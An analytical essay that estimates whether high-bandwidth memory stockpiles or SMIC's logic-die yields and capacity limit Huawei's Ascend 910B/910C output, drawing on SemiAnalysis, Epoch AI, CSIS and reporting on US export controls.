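# Is high-bandwidth memory the limit on Huawei's Ascend chip output?

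## How an Ascend chip is assembled and what can limit output

Ascend is Huawei's line of chips for training and running AI models, and probably the most widely deployed Chinese alternative to the chips of the American company Nvidia. Huawei designs the chips but depends on other firms for the main parts. The processor silicon has come from TSMC in Taiwan and from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The high-bandwidth memory (HBM) has come mostly from South Korea, and China's CXMT is the hoped-for replacement. US export controls now block most of the foreign supply, and analysts disagree about which shortage limits output more. The research institute Epoch AI holds that HBM limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) agree in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. Others blame SMIC's low yields and scarce capacity,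 or losses when the parts are joined. Much of this dispute is about counting, which depends on what goes into one chip.

### The parts

People use "chip" to mean either a single piece of silicon, properly called a die, or the finished device with everything in it, properly called a package. Output figures for Ascend count packages.

The package contains one or more logic dies, which do the computing, and stacks of HBM next to them. The dies and stacks sit on an interposer, usually a piece of silicon with dense copper wiring. The interposer is needed because the link between logic and memory requires thousands of tiny wires, far more than a circuit board can carry.

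Zakaria (2025), in *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*, divides a high-bandwidth memory (HBM) stack into three components: dies of DRAM (the ordinary working memory of computers), a base die that routes signals in and out, and the bonding that holds the dies together. Vertical connections through the silicon let the layers work as one unit. Most of the stacks Huawei has stockpiled have eight DRAM dies.

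A logic die can only work on data that has reached it, and language models need an unusually large amount of data when they generate text. In the first phase, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once and uses each of the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) many times per fetch, so arithmetic speed usually limits how fast it runs. In the second phase, decode, it produces the answer one token, or word fragment, at a time. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, explains that the chip then uses the weights it loads for one token only once before the next step, and its arithmetic units sit idle while the weights load.

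Huawei's 910C can read 3.2 terabytes per second from its memory. If a model has 64 GB of weights and uses all of them for every token, reading them takes 20 milliseconds per token. A single user therefore gets at most 50 tokens a second, even with a faster logic die.

Operators reduce the problem by batching, so that one read of the weights serves many users. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) lists batching among the software remedies. Batching is only a partial remedy, because each conversation has its own key-value cache, a store of intermediate results, and the chip must read each cache separately. That part of decode stays short of bandwidth at any batch size. Slower memory can still be useful for prefill, and Huawei aims its 2026 Ascend 950PR, which has half the bandwidth of the 910C, at that work. But the 910B and 910C use HBM, and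 the count below covers those two chips.

The 910B has one logic die. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* gives its size as 21.32 by 31.22 mm, or about 666 mm², based on published die shots. According to Epoch AI, the largest single logic die anyone can make is roughly 850 mm², so a designer who wants twice the computing power has to add a second die.

The best source on the chips' memory is an endnote by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), based on Huawei's technical documents. The 910B1, 910B2 and 910B3 each appear to have four 16 GB memory stacks, while the 910B4 appears to have only two.

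The 910C joins two 910B logic dies in one package. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), a technical account of a Huawei system with 384 of these chips, confirms that each has two identical compute dies, which share eight memory stacks. (It calls the chip "Ascend 910", as do several other papers.) *HyperOffload* (2026) also gives eight stacks. The figures for memory capacity and bandwidth come from papers by people who program the chip. *AMLA* (2025) lists 64 GB and 1.6 TB/s for each die, and *SMC-AI* (2026), a paper on using the chips to simulate atoms, gives totals of 128 GB and 3.2 TB/s.

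| | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C |
|---|---|---|
| Logic dies | 1 | 2 |
| HBM stacks of 16 GB | 4 (910B4: 2) | 8 |
| Memory | 64 GB (910B4: 32 GB) | 128 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1.6 TB/s (910B4: 0.8 TB/s) | 3.2 TB/s |

These figures are consistent. Eight stacks with a combined bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s provide 400 GB/s each, just under the 410 GB/s that CSET cites as the maximum for HBM2E, the generation of memory in question. CSET said early on that Huawei had cut the 910C back to the level of the 910B, because later documents listed 24 cores where earlier ones listed 50. But the newer papers list 24 cores on each of the two dies, so the lower number may only reflect a switch to counting cores per die.

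The 910B and 910C both need four memory stacks per logic die, so Huawei cannot get around a memory shortage by making 910Bs instead of 910Cs. The exception is the 910B4, which needs fewer stacks per die but has only half the memory.

### Counting finished chips

Let L be the number of good logic dies Huawei has for some period, S the number of stacks, and K the number of packages its assembly lines can start. Let p be the packaging yield, the share of assembled packages that still work. Then:

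**finished 910Cs = p × min(L/2, S/8, K)**

The "min" takes the smallest of the three numbers. The input that gives that number is the binding constraint because it runs out first, and adding more of the other two does not raise output. For the 910B, the divisors are 1 and 4. L counts only working dies, so it already accounts for SMIC's die yield (the share of dies on a wafer that work fully). A better die yield raises L but does not change S.

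Suppose Huawei has 1,000,000 good dies, 3,200,000 memory stacks, lines that can start 600,000 packages, and a packaging yield of 75%. The dies are enough for 500,000 packages and the stacks for 400,000. Memory is therefore the limit, and Huawei starts 400,000 packages, gets 300,000 working chips, and has 200,000 good dies left over. The table changes one of these numbers at a time.

| Change from the starting case | Dies allow (L/2) | Stacks allow (S/8) | Lines allow (K) | Finished chips | What binds |
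|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 | Memory |
| 200,000 more good dies | 600,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 300,000 | Memory |
| 1,600,000 more stacks | 500,000 | 600,000 | 600,000 | 375,000 | Logic dies |
| Packaging yield of 90% | 500,000 | 400,000 | 600,000 | 360,000 | Memory |
| Lines can start only 350,000 | 500,000 | 400,000 | 350,000 | 262,500 | Packaging capacity |

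Industry sources estimated that roughly 75% of 910Cs survived packaging in early 2025, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, in its *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. At that rate, Huawei uses about 2.7 dies and 10.7 memory stacks for each working chip, which contains only 2 dies and 8 stacks.

That is a serious loss, but it doesn't affect whether dies or memory run out first. When a package fails, both its dies and its stacks are lost, so p multiplies both counts and cancels out. If only dies and stacks are considered, memory runs out first whenever S is less than 4L, whether packaging yield is 50% or 95%.

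The 75% applies to both the dies and the memory. In the starting case, someone who applied it only to the dies would get 375,000 chips from logic and 400,000 from memory, and would wrongly conclude that logic was the limit. The 75% cancels out of the comparison only if a failed package loses both its dies and its memory. If workers could recover good stacks from failed packages and reuse them, the memory would be enough for more chips than the formula gives.

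Packaging capacity, K, is a term in the "min" alongside the dies and the stacks, so a shortage of assembly lines could limit output by itself. At least inside Huawei, this would be easy to recognise because good dies and good stacks would both pile up.

### Why the answer depends on the year

Huawei can store the dies and memory stacks it doesn't use this year and use them next year, so what limits output depends on the period being considered and on how many of each Huawei already has when that period begins.

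A manufacturer with a fixed stock of memory stacks could be limited by logic dies one year and by memory the next. Suppose it starts with 6,000,000 stacks and can get no more. In the first year it has 800,000 good dies, enough for 400,000 packages, which use 3,200,000 stacks, so the supply of dies is the limit. In the second year its foundry delivers 1,200,000 good dies, enough for 600,000 packages, but the remaining 2,800,000 stacks are enough for only 350,000, so memory now limits output. A manufacturer that foresaw this might also ration its stacks in the first year and finish fewer chips than the formula permits, so the formula gives only the maximum output.

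Claims about what limits Ascend output need dates, because the main limit may have shifted from SMIC's production in 2024 to memory by 2026. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues judged that logic was "currently not the binding constraint" and expected a memory shortage by the end of that year, as the stock of foreign memory ran out. They also wrote that SMIC had struggled to get production going, and that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without dies from TSMC.

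Epoch AI calls HBM the binding constraint for the near term and expects the constraint to start shifting by 2028 towards the weaker performance of each chip. Weaker performance holds down Huawei's total computing power relative to Nvidia's, but it doesn't affect the number of packages Huawei can produce.

### The two US rules

The question took its present form in the winter of 2024–25, when the US Commerce Department's export-control office acted to restrict both inputs within a seven-week period.

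The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls on HBM on 2 December 2024. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) took effect the same day but gave exporters until 31 December to comply with the HBM provisions. It requires a licence to send China HBM that delivers more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of its area, and it sets a presumption of denial for buyers with Chinese headquarters or a Chinese parent company. The rule also covers stacks made abroad with US technology, so it can apply to Korean suppliers. The stated aim was to slow China's efforts to make its own advanced AI chips, which relied on imported HBM.

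The official text of the memory controls states that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold. By that reading, new HBM2E, the type Huawei mainly used, was off limits too, although Patel and colleagues describe the controls as covering only memory more advanced than HBM2E. The controls do not cover HBM that already shares a package with a processor. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025) reported that suppliers were using this gap to ship stacks to China attached to cheap logic dies, from which buyers could remove them.

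The rule on foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs, followed on 15 January 2025 and took effect a day later, according to the Federal Register's record of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its target was the use of front companies. The announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025), describes a broader licence requirement for foundries and packaging firms that export certain advanced chips. An exporter escapes it in three cases:

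- an approved or authorised designer attests that the chip falls below the performance threshold;
- the foundry packages the chip itself, outside Macau and a list of restricted countries that includes China, and verifies the number of transistors;
- an approved packaging company verifies that number.

The same announcement added Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, to the Entity List, a US trade blacklist. Patel and colleagues say Huawei had bought about $500 million of TSMC wafers through Sophgo.

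CSIS thought the foundry rule would probably stop Chinese AI chip firms from using TSMC, even through shell companies, but warned that an approved designer might be tempted to act as a go-between. By then Huawei had stockpiled more than two million TSMC dies, according to CSIS, and some 13 million HBM stacks, according to SemiAnalysis. To the extent that the rules hold, Huawei can't replenish these stockpiles from abroad, and any new supply has to come from SMIC for logic and from CXMT and its domestic partners for memory.

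### What was inside the 910C

Physical evidence of this dependence came from TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to study them. TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had a 910C and had finished its first analyses. The findings became widely known on 3 October, when Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found logic dies from TSMC and components from Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory makers, in multiple samples. The HBM was of an older generation.

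TSMC did not dispute that it had made the die. Notebookcheck reported TSMC's reply that this was the same die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that production and sales had stopped since then. This is consistent with Huawei using stockpiled dies. In a December 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary, the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2025) cited the teardown as evidence that Huawei's flagship chip came from Taiwan and South Korea. He doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, or even at all, from domestic parts.

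The teardown is weaker evidence for that second point. It shows where the parts in the samples came from, and Bloomberg reported foreign components in "at least some" of the processors. SMIC was also making Ascend dies in the same period, and a handful of opened packages are too few to establish what share of the 910Cs contained SMIC's dies.

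## How many Ascend chips the available memory can make

Chinese firms stockpiled enough foreign HBM before the controls took hold to make more than a million 910Cs, while CXMT has so far produced little HBM. Whether memory limits Ascend production therefore depends on how fast Huawei used up the stockpile and how soon CXMT could replace it.

### The 13 million stacks

Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Samsung had directly supplied China with 11.4 million HBM stacks. Samsung shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, between the announcement of the controls and the compliance date. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million. Samsung had failed to get its HBM into Western AI chips, so it sold to Chinese customers, who passed the stacks on to Huawei.

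A 910C takes eight stacks, so 13 million stacks are enough for 1,625,000 chips, which SemiAnalysis rounds to 1.6 million. That is how many packages Huawei could start, but some fail. If 80% survive packaging, the same memory yields 1.3 million working chips, and at 75% it yields about 1.2 million. SemiAnalysis's figure also assumes that every stack went to Huawei.

Patel and colleagues expected the foreign stock to run out by the end of 2025, and claimed that memory was already limiting that year's output. They expected Huawei to make 805,000 Ascends that year, and said it had access to enough logic dies to make more, but not enough HBM.

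### Did the stock run out in 2025?

SemiAnalysis's own output figures allow a check on this. The arithmetic here is new and not SemiAnalysis's. They put output at 507,000 units in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. If all the 2024 units were 910Bs with four stacks each, they contained about 2.0 million stacks. The 2025 units contained about 5.8 million. The total is 7.9 million, and it rises if some of the 2024 units were 910Cs. (It falls if many of the 910Bs were the 910B4 version, which has only two stacks.)

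Packaging losses raise the number of stacks used to 9.8 million at an 80% yield and 10.5 million at 75%. That leaves 2.5 to 3.2 million of the 13 million stacks, so the stock can have run out by the end of 2025 only if other buyers took roughly a fifth to a quarter of it.

That is plausible, since Cambricon and other Chinese chip designers need HBM too. Epoch AI assumes that 20% of the stock, or 2.6 million stacks, went to companies other than Huawei. With that share and a packaging yield of 75%, the calculation gives almost exactly SemiAnalysis's date. But the 20% share is an extra assumption, and it is inconsistent with dividing all 13 million stacks by eight to get Huawei's potential output.

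There is also some doubt about which chips to subtract from the 13 million stacks. Huawei could not have used the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 in chips it had finished earlier that year. If Chinese firms held the 13 million at the end of 2024, only the 2025 chips should be subtracted. At an 80% yield, those chips used about 7.3 million stacks, so other buyers would have had to take the remaining 5.7 million.

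So the claim that memory already limited output in 2025 is the weaker part of SemiAnalysis's case, because a company with millions of spare stacks isn't short of memory unless it is saving them for the following year.

### Epoch AI's subtraction

Epoch AI did a similar calculation in 2026 and found that Huawei still had some of the stock left. Epoch started from the same 13 million stacks, so its result does not independently confirm the size of the stock. It assumed that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, that each holds 16 GB, and that 80% of packages survive assembly. It then subtracted from Huawei's share the memory used for about 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs in late 2024 and 2025.

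| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's stacks | 13 million × 80% | 10.4 million |
| Huawei's memory | 10.4 million × 16 GB | 166.4 million GB |
| Memory in finished 910Bs | 300,000 × 64 GB | 19.2 million GB |
| Memory in finished 910Cs | 610,000 × 128 GB | 78.1 million GB |
| Memory used, with packaging losses | 97.3 million GB ÷ 80% | 121.6 million GB |
| Memory left for 2026 | 166.4 million − 121.6 million GB | 44.8 million GB |
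| 910Cs Huawei can start | 44.8 million GB ÷ 128 GB | 350,000 |
| 910Cs that work | 350,000 × 80% | 280,000 |

Epoch AI raises the 280,000 to 430,000 on the view that smuggled memory spared some of the stock in 2025.

The calculation reduces to one line:

**working 910Cs left for 2026 = 1,625,000 × Huawei's share × packaging yield − 760,000**

The 1,625,000 figure is the 13 million stacks divided by eight. The 760,000 figure is what Huawei had already made, measured in 910C equivalents. It includes 610,000 910Cs and 300,000 910Bs, with each 910B counted as half a 910C because it holds half as much memory. The formula assumes that the packaging yield stayed the same.

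Packaging yield affects how many working 910Cs Huawei can make from its remaining memory, because every failed package uses up eight memory stacks that Huawei can't replace. It doesn't affect whether dies or memory run out first. The next table shows how many working 910Cs Huawei could make under different assumptions.

| Huawei's share of the stock | Packaging yield 75% | Packaging yield 80% | Packaging yield 90% |
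|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | none | 20,000 | 118,000 |
| 70% | 93,000 | 150,000 | 264,000 |
| 80% | 215,000 | 280,000 | 410,000 |
| 90% | 337,000 | 410,000 | 556,000 |
| 100% | 459,000 | 540,000 | 703,000 |

The answer varies widely because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. At an 80% packaging yield, a ten-point change in Huawei's share changes the answer by 130,000 chips. At an 80% share, a five-point change in packaging yield changes it by 65,000. In the top left cell, Huawei would have run out of memory before finishing the chips that Epoch AI credits it with, so either its share was higher than 60% or some memory came from elsewhere.

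The yield has some support from industry sources, discussed in the next section. Epoch AI's 80% share for Huawei has less support. It matches Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's share of China's AI computing output, which is a reasonable guide to who wanted the memory, but nobody has published a record of who received it.

The estimate of past production matters just as much. Applying the same formula to SemiAnalysis's output figures, which cover all of 2024, leaves enough memory for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. SemiAnalysis expects the stock to run out at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI expects it to run out during 2026, mostly because they use different estimates of past production.

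Lower production figures imply that the memory shortage will arrive later. According to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, Huawei had told customers it was ready to sell 200,000 910Cs by the end of 2025, with about 100,000 more reserved for its own cloud business. If Huawei made only those 300,000 910Cs, and Epoch AI's other numbers are right, the leftover memory would be enough for 590,000 more, so something other than memory limited output in 2025.

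### Why CSIS saw enough memory

CSIS came to what looks like the opposite conclusion in March 2025. It started from Huawei's stock of TSMC dies, which was enough for a million 910Cs, and thought Huawei likely had the HBM to go with them. News of the planned controls had leaked in August 2024, about four months before they took effect, which gave Huawei plenty of time to buy. Industry sources also told CSIS that Huawei had stockpiled enough HBM, mostly from Samsung and possibly through shell companies, for at least a year of production at the rate it expected.

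SemiAnalysis's later count supports this judgement. A million 910C packages need 8 million stacks, and Huawei had 10.4 million even if a fifth of the total went to others. (A million *working* 910Cs would need 10 million at an 80% packaging yield, or 10.7 million at the 75% that CSIS reported, so that would have been close.)

But how long a year's stock lasts depends on how fast Huawei makes chips. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of 2025 output and an 80% packaging yield, Huawei uses about 7.3 million stacks a year. Starting from January 2025, 10.4 million stacks would last 17 months, until about the end of May 2026. If Huawei doubled its output, they would last less than nine months. So memory could have been sufficient in March 2025, as CSIS says, and still run short in 2026, as SemiAnalysis says.

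The two also considered different sets of dies. CSIS was confident about memory for the TSMC dies, which were a fixed quantity. Those dies need 8 million stacks, which leaves Huawei with 2.4 million, enough for 600,000 dies from SMIC. SMIC can keep making dies after that, and each additional die needs four more stacks. CSIS was less sure about memory for this new production, and called the amount of HBM Huawei had on hand "unclear" when discussing how many 910Cs SMIC's planned capacity might support.

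### The forecast for 2026

Once the foreign stock is gone, Huawei depends on new supply. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make only about 2 million stacks in 2026, which they said would be enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At eight stacks per chip, 2 million stacks are enough for 250,000 chips, and 300,000 chips would need 2.4 million. Neither figure accounts for packaging losses. At an 80% yield, 2 million stacks would make 200,000 working chips.

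They contrasted this with the more than 5 million 910Cs Huawei could make if it had all the memory it could use. That many chips would need at least 40 million stacks, twenty times the CXMT forecast. The 5 million depends on their optimistic view of SMIC, but under that forecast memory would still be the tighter limit if SMIC could support only a fifth as many chips. Huawei would then have dies for a million 910Cs and new memory for a quarter of them.

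Patel and colleagues cited the trade talks between China and the United States as supporting evidence. Free Malaysia Today's *China wants US to relax AI chip-export controls for trade deal* (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that Chinese officials had told experts in Washington they wanted looser restrictions on HBM. Patel and colleagues found it telling that Beijing had not asked for access to TSMC or for lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto wafers. Those would be the obvious requests if logic were the main problem.

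This is suggestive, but I wouldn't put much weight on it.

Beijing may have asked for looser memory controls because it judged that Washington would never give way on TSMC or lithography, and a newspaper account of one request is not a full list of demands. The request could also reflect a memory shortage that China expects next year rather than one it has now. Semafor's *China pushes for looser chip controls in US trade talks* (2025) quoted an insider as saying that relaxing the controls would be "a gift to Huawei and SMIC". SMIC makes no HBM, but it would gain if more memory let Huawei use more of SMIC's dies.

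### From CXMT's wafers to Ascend chips

CXMT has plenty of factory capacity but uses very little of it for HBM, and much of the HBM it makes doesn't work. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimated that only about 5,000 of CXMT's 265,000 wafers per month went to HBM at the end of 2025. They expected nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 55,000 by the end of 2027. For stacks of eight HBM3 dies, they assumed that 35% of the dies pass testing and 70% of the stacks survive assembly, which gives an overall yield of about 25%.

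If a wafer holds 500 memory dies, a round number chosen for illustration, a thousand wafers carry 500,000 dies, of which 175,000 work. These are enough for about 21,900 stacks, of which about 15,300 survive assembly. With eight stacks in each package, Huawei can start roughly 1,900 910Cs. On these assumptions, 2 million stacks take about 131,000 wafers, or 11,000 a month over a year. That is between the 5,000 wafers a month at the start of 2026 and the 30,000 expected at the end, so the forecast was at least plausible.

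Epoch AI treats the 30,000 as the rate CXMT reaches at the end of the year, and allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing an Ascend chip. Because the rise is so steep, these two adjustments together cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from domestic HBM by three quarters, to about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. The memory would come from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC.

Epoch AI's estimate looks similar to SemiAnalysis's 250,000 to 300,000 chips, but the 950DT has four stacks of memory and the 910C has eight. The chips in Epoch AI's estimate contain about 960,000 stacks, less than half of SemiAnalysis's 2 million. Epoch AI also says the 16 GB stacks in the old stock don't suit the 950DT, so Huawei would use them up in 910Cs.

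CXMT could give more wafers to HBM, but it has good commercial reasons not to. Wang and colleagues calculate that ordinary memory gives more than three times as many bits per wafer, at higher margins. The prospectus for CXMT's share offering doesn't mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect government pressure to increase the allocation. According to a Korean report relayed by Wccftech, CXMT plans to devote much more to HBM3, 20% of its production or about 60,000 wafers. Even if that plan is real, most of the memory on those wafers would be lost at a 25% yield.

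Events in 2026 suggest that 2 million stacks was too many. Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that CXMT's HBM3 was delayed until the second half of the year. Zakaria had already cited experts who doubted that its yield would exceed 40% before the second half, partly because CXMT was adopting a new bonding method that heats all the dies in a stack at once. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* later reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, the generation after HBM3.

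In late October, two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that only 20% to 30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix (*China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, 2026). One of them expected limited production to begin within two months. They said CXMT was going ahead despite the low yields because Chinese AI chipmakers couldn't get enough advanced memory to raise output. This is more direct evidence of a shortage than the trade talks, though it comes from anonymous sources and concerns the whole industry, not Huawei alone. On 25 November, *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume.

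Huawei may have a source of memory that these estimates miss. It says its 950 chips use two memory technologies of its own, HiBL 1.0 and HiZQ 2.0, but TrendForce notes that Huawei hasn't disclosed who makes them or where. If another factory is producing HBM-class memory for Huawei, the company can get more than CXMT's troubles suggest.

Epoch AI estimates that 2.8 million stacks from the old stock were left at the start of 2026. SemiAnalysis's figure for CXMT adds 2 million, assuming that Huawei gets all of them and can use them in 910Cs. The total of 4.8 million is enough for 1.2 million logic dies, so memory runs out first if Huawei has more good dies than that. Without any CXMT memory, there are enough stacks for 700,000 dies.

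## How many Ascend chips the available logic dies can make

Huawei gets the logic dies it pairs with memory from SMIC and from the die bank, a stock of Ascend dies that TSMC made before it learned that Huawei was the real customer.

### The die bank

CSIS's figure of more than 2 million TSMC dies comes from government officials. Patel and colleagues put the total at more than 2.9 million. The chairman of the House Select Committee on China wrote of nearly three million chips, as did McGuire in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. These higher figures may come from the same source, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

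| Estimate | Dies | 910Cs Huawei can start | Working 910Cs at 75% packaging yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 2,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 750,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | 2,900,000 | 1,450,000 | 1,090,000 |

How much Huawei has needed SMIC so far depends on the size of the stockpile. By Patel and colleagues' output figures, the Ascend chips made in 2024 and 2025 contained about 2.0 million logic dies. Allowing for packaging losses, Huawei would have used 2.5 to 2.6 million. A stockpile of 2.9 million could have supplied all of those chips, with roughly 300,000 to 400,000 dies left over. If the stockpile was only 2 million, SMIC would have had to make the remaining half a million or so.

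In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's bank of logic dies to run out by about June 2026. After that, Huawei would depend on SMIC for new dies.

### Sixteen good dies per wafer

CSIS worked out SMIC's output from the size of the die, 665.61 mm². A standard wafer is a disc 300 mm across, with an area of about 70,700 mm². Dividing one by the other gives 106 dies, but rectangles don't fit neatly into a circle, and CSIS counts roughly 80 whole ones. A source told CSIS that about 20% of them are fully functional:

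**80 dies × 20% = 16 good dies per wafer**

That is enough for eight 910Cs, of which six survive packaging at a 75% yield.

The 20% yield is disputed. In February 2025 the Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40%, up from 20% a year earlier, according to TrendForce's *China Advances in AI Chips* (2025). The improvement had made the Ascend line profitable for the first time, and Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS's industry sources rejected the 40% figure and said the yield was still 20%. CSIS suggested that the newspaper's sources might have counted dies that work but have degraded performance.

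If that is the explanation, the right number depends on what Huawei does with the slower dies. CSIS says Huawei's customers have little demand for them. But a slow die needs as much memory as a fast one, so if Huawei did package and sell the slower dies, 40% would be the better figure for working out which part runs out first.

Trivium China's *Huawei plans to push Ascend 910C into mass production in 2025* (2024) relayed a Reuters yield figure of 20% for the 910C and gave 50% for the 910B. The two figures are unlikely to both be die yields, because the 910C contains two 910B dies. The 20% may be the yield of finished chips. If half of all dies work and a factory pairs them without testing, a quarter of the pairs have two good dies, and a 75% packaging yield lowers that to 19%. This is only a guess, as chipmakers normally test dies before packaging them.

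SMIC's phone chips offer a rough check. Defects land more or less at random, so a large die is more likely to catch one, and yield falls exponentially with area:

**die yield = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)**

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, the larger Ascend die would have a yield of about 18%, close to CSIS's figure of 20%. To reach 40% on the Ascend die, SMIC would need a yield of about 83% on the phone chip, which is above CSIS's estimate of 50% to 70%.

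This supports the lower figure but doesn't prove it. The formula treats every defect as fatal, but some are harmless and designers can add spare circuits to work around others. Low yields aren't unusual for big dies either. CSIS notes that only about 41.5% of Nvidia's dies were free of defects when the company moved to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020.

### How many wafers SMIC can process

SMIC makes the 910B's dies on N+2, one of its 7 nm-class processes. "7 nm" refers to a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more densely packed circuits. In March 2025, CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm capacity at 20,000 wafers per month and reported that SMIC expected to reach 50,000 by the end of the year.

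The expected jump came from moving equipment within China. SMIC already had enough lithography machines but lacked American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting the layers of a chip. CSIS's sources said that two other Chinese chipmakers and a Huawei factory bought such tools, partly by telling the sellers they would make only less advanced chips, and that the tools then went to SMIC. The extra inspection equipment should also help SMIC raise its yield.

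Patel and colleagues made a similar estimate, which they called conservative. They expected SMIC to have 45,000 wafers per month of capacity at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027.

Nikkei Asia's later report, *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, put the country's current output of advanced chips much lower, at less than 20,000 wafers, with a target of 100,000 in one to two years. Design & Reuse's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) had repeated these figures by 25 February 2026, after SMIC was supposed to have reached 50,000. Factories may finish fewer wafers than their installed machines could process, which would explain some of the gap. Unless that difference accounts for most of it, SMIC missed its target by a wide margin.

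The next table shows what each capacity would yield at 16 good dies per wafer if SMIC made only Ascend chips, which CSIS considers unlikely.

| Wafers per month | Good dies per year | 910Cs Huawei can start per year |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 3.8 million | 1.9 million |
| 45,000 | 8.6 million | 4.3 million |
| 50,000 | 9.6 million | 4.8 million |
| 60,000 | 11.5 million | 5.8 million |

### Why SemiAnalysis stopped worrying about SMIC

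Patel and colleagues concluded that SMIC would no longer limit Ascend production because even a small share of its wafers can make many dies. They wrote that at most 20,000 wafers per month would be enough for millions of dies. (They wrote millions "per month", but 20,000 wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies, including defective ones, so they must mean per year.) They also wrote that a single-digit percentage of SMIC's capacity would produce more than a million dies.

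At CSIS's yield, making a million good dies a year takes about 5,200 wafers per month. That is 12% of SemiAnalysis's capacity figure for the end of 2025 and 9% of its figure for 2026, so the claim holds only with either the 2026 capacity or a somewhat better yield.

They also thought SMIC could free up wafers for Ascend. Xiaomi and Oppo, two other Chinese phone makers, can still order chips from TSMC, so Huawei could make fewer phone chips without leaving China short of phones. They believed Huawei was getting its server processors and networking chips from TSMC through shell companies, which would leave more of SMIC's capacity for Ascend.

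Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make about 2.5 million dies in 2025, enough for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. At CSIS's 20% yield, that would take 13,000 wafers per month, or about two thirds of China's advanced output by Nikkei Asia's figure. Yet they also say that Ascend gets a relatively low share of SMIC's capacity, so their forecast requires a higher yield than CSIS's, more SMIC capacity than Nikkei Asia's figure implies, or both.

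### The crossover between dies and memory

The calculation below finds the number of SMIC wafers per month at which logic dies and memory run out at the same time. It is new, but its inputs come from CSIS and SemiAnalysis.

Let W be the wafers SMIC gives to Ascend each month, y the die yield, and S the number of stacks Huawei can use in a year. A wafer holds 80 dies, and each good die needs four stacks, so the two supplies match when:

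**12 × 80 × y × W = S ÷ 4**

which gives:

**W = S ÷ (3,840 × y)**

With more wafers than this, memory runs out first. With fewer, logic does. Packaging yield cancels out here too.

| Stacks used in a year | Crossover at 20% die yield | Crossover at 40% die yield |
|---|---|---|
| 13 million (the whole foreign stockpile) | 16,900 wafers per month | 8,500 |
| 4.8 million (the estimate for 2026) | 6,250 | 3,125 |
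| 2 million (SemiAnalysis's forecast for CXMT alone) | 2,600 | 1,300 |

The investment bank Morgan Stanley expected SMIC to devote about 7,000 wafers per month to AI chips in 2025, mostly for Ascend, and 18,000 by 2027, according to Zafar in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*. The bank estimated the 910B's yield at 30% in 2025, rising to 70% in 2027.

If Huawei tried to use all 13 million HBM stacks in one year, 7,000 wafers per month would be too few at either yield, and logic dies would limit output. If it had only CXMT's 2 million stacks, 7,000 wafers per month would be more than twice what it needed, even at a 20% yield. Poor yields at SMIC could therefore limit output while foreign memory was plentiful, but they hardly matter once Huawei has only domestic HBM.

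In 2026 the supplies of logic dies and memory are more closely matched. At a 20% yield, 7,000 wafers per month give 1.34 million good dies a year, and the estimated 4.8 million HBM stacks are enough for 1.2 million of them. Memory still runs out first, but a modest error in any of the inputs could reverse the result.

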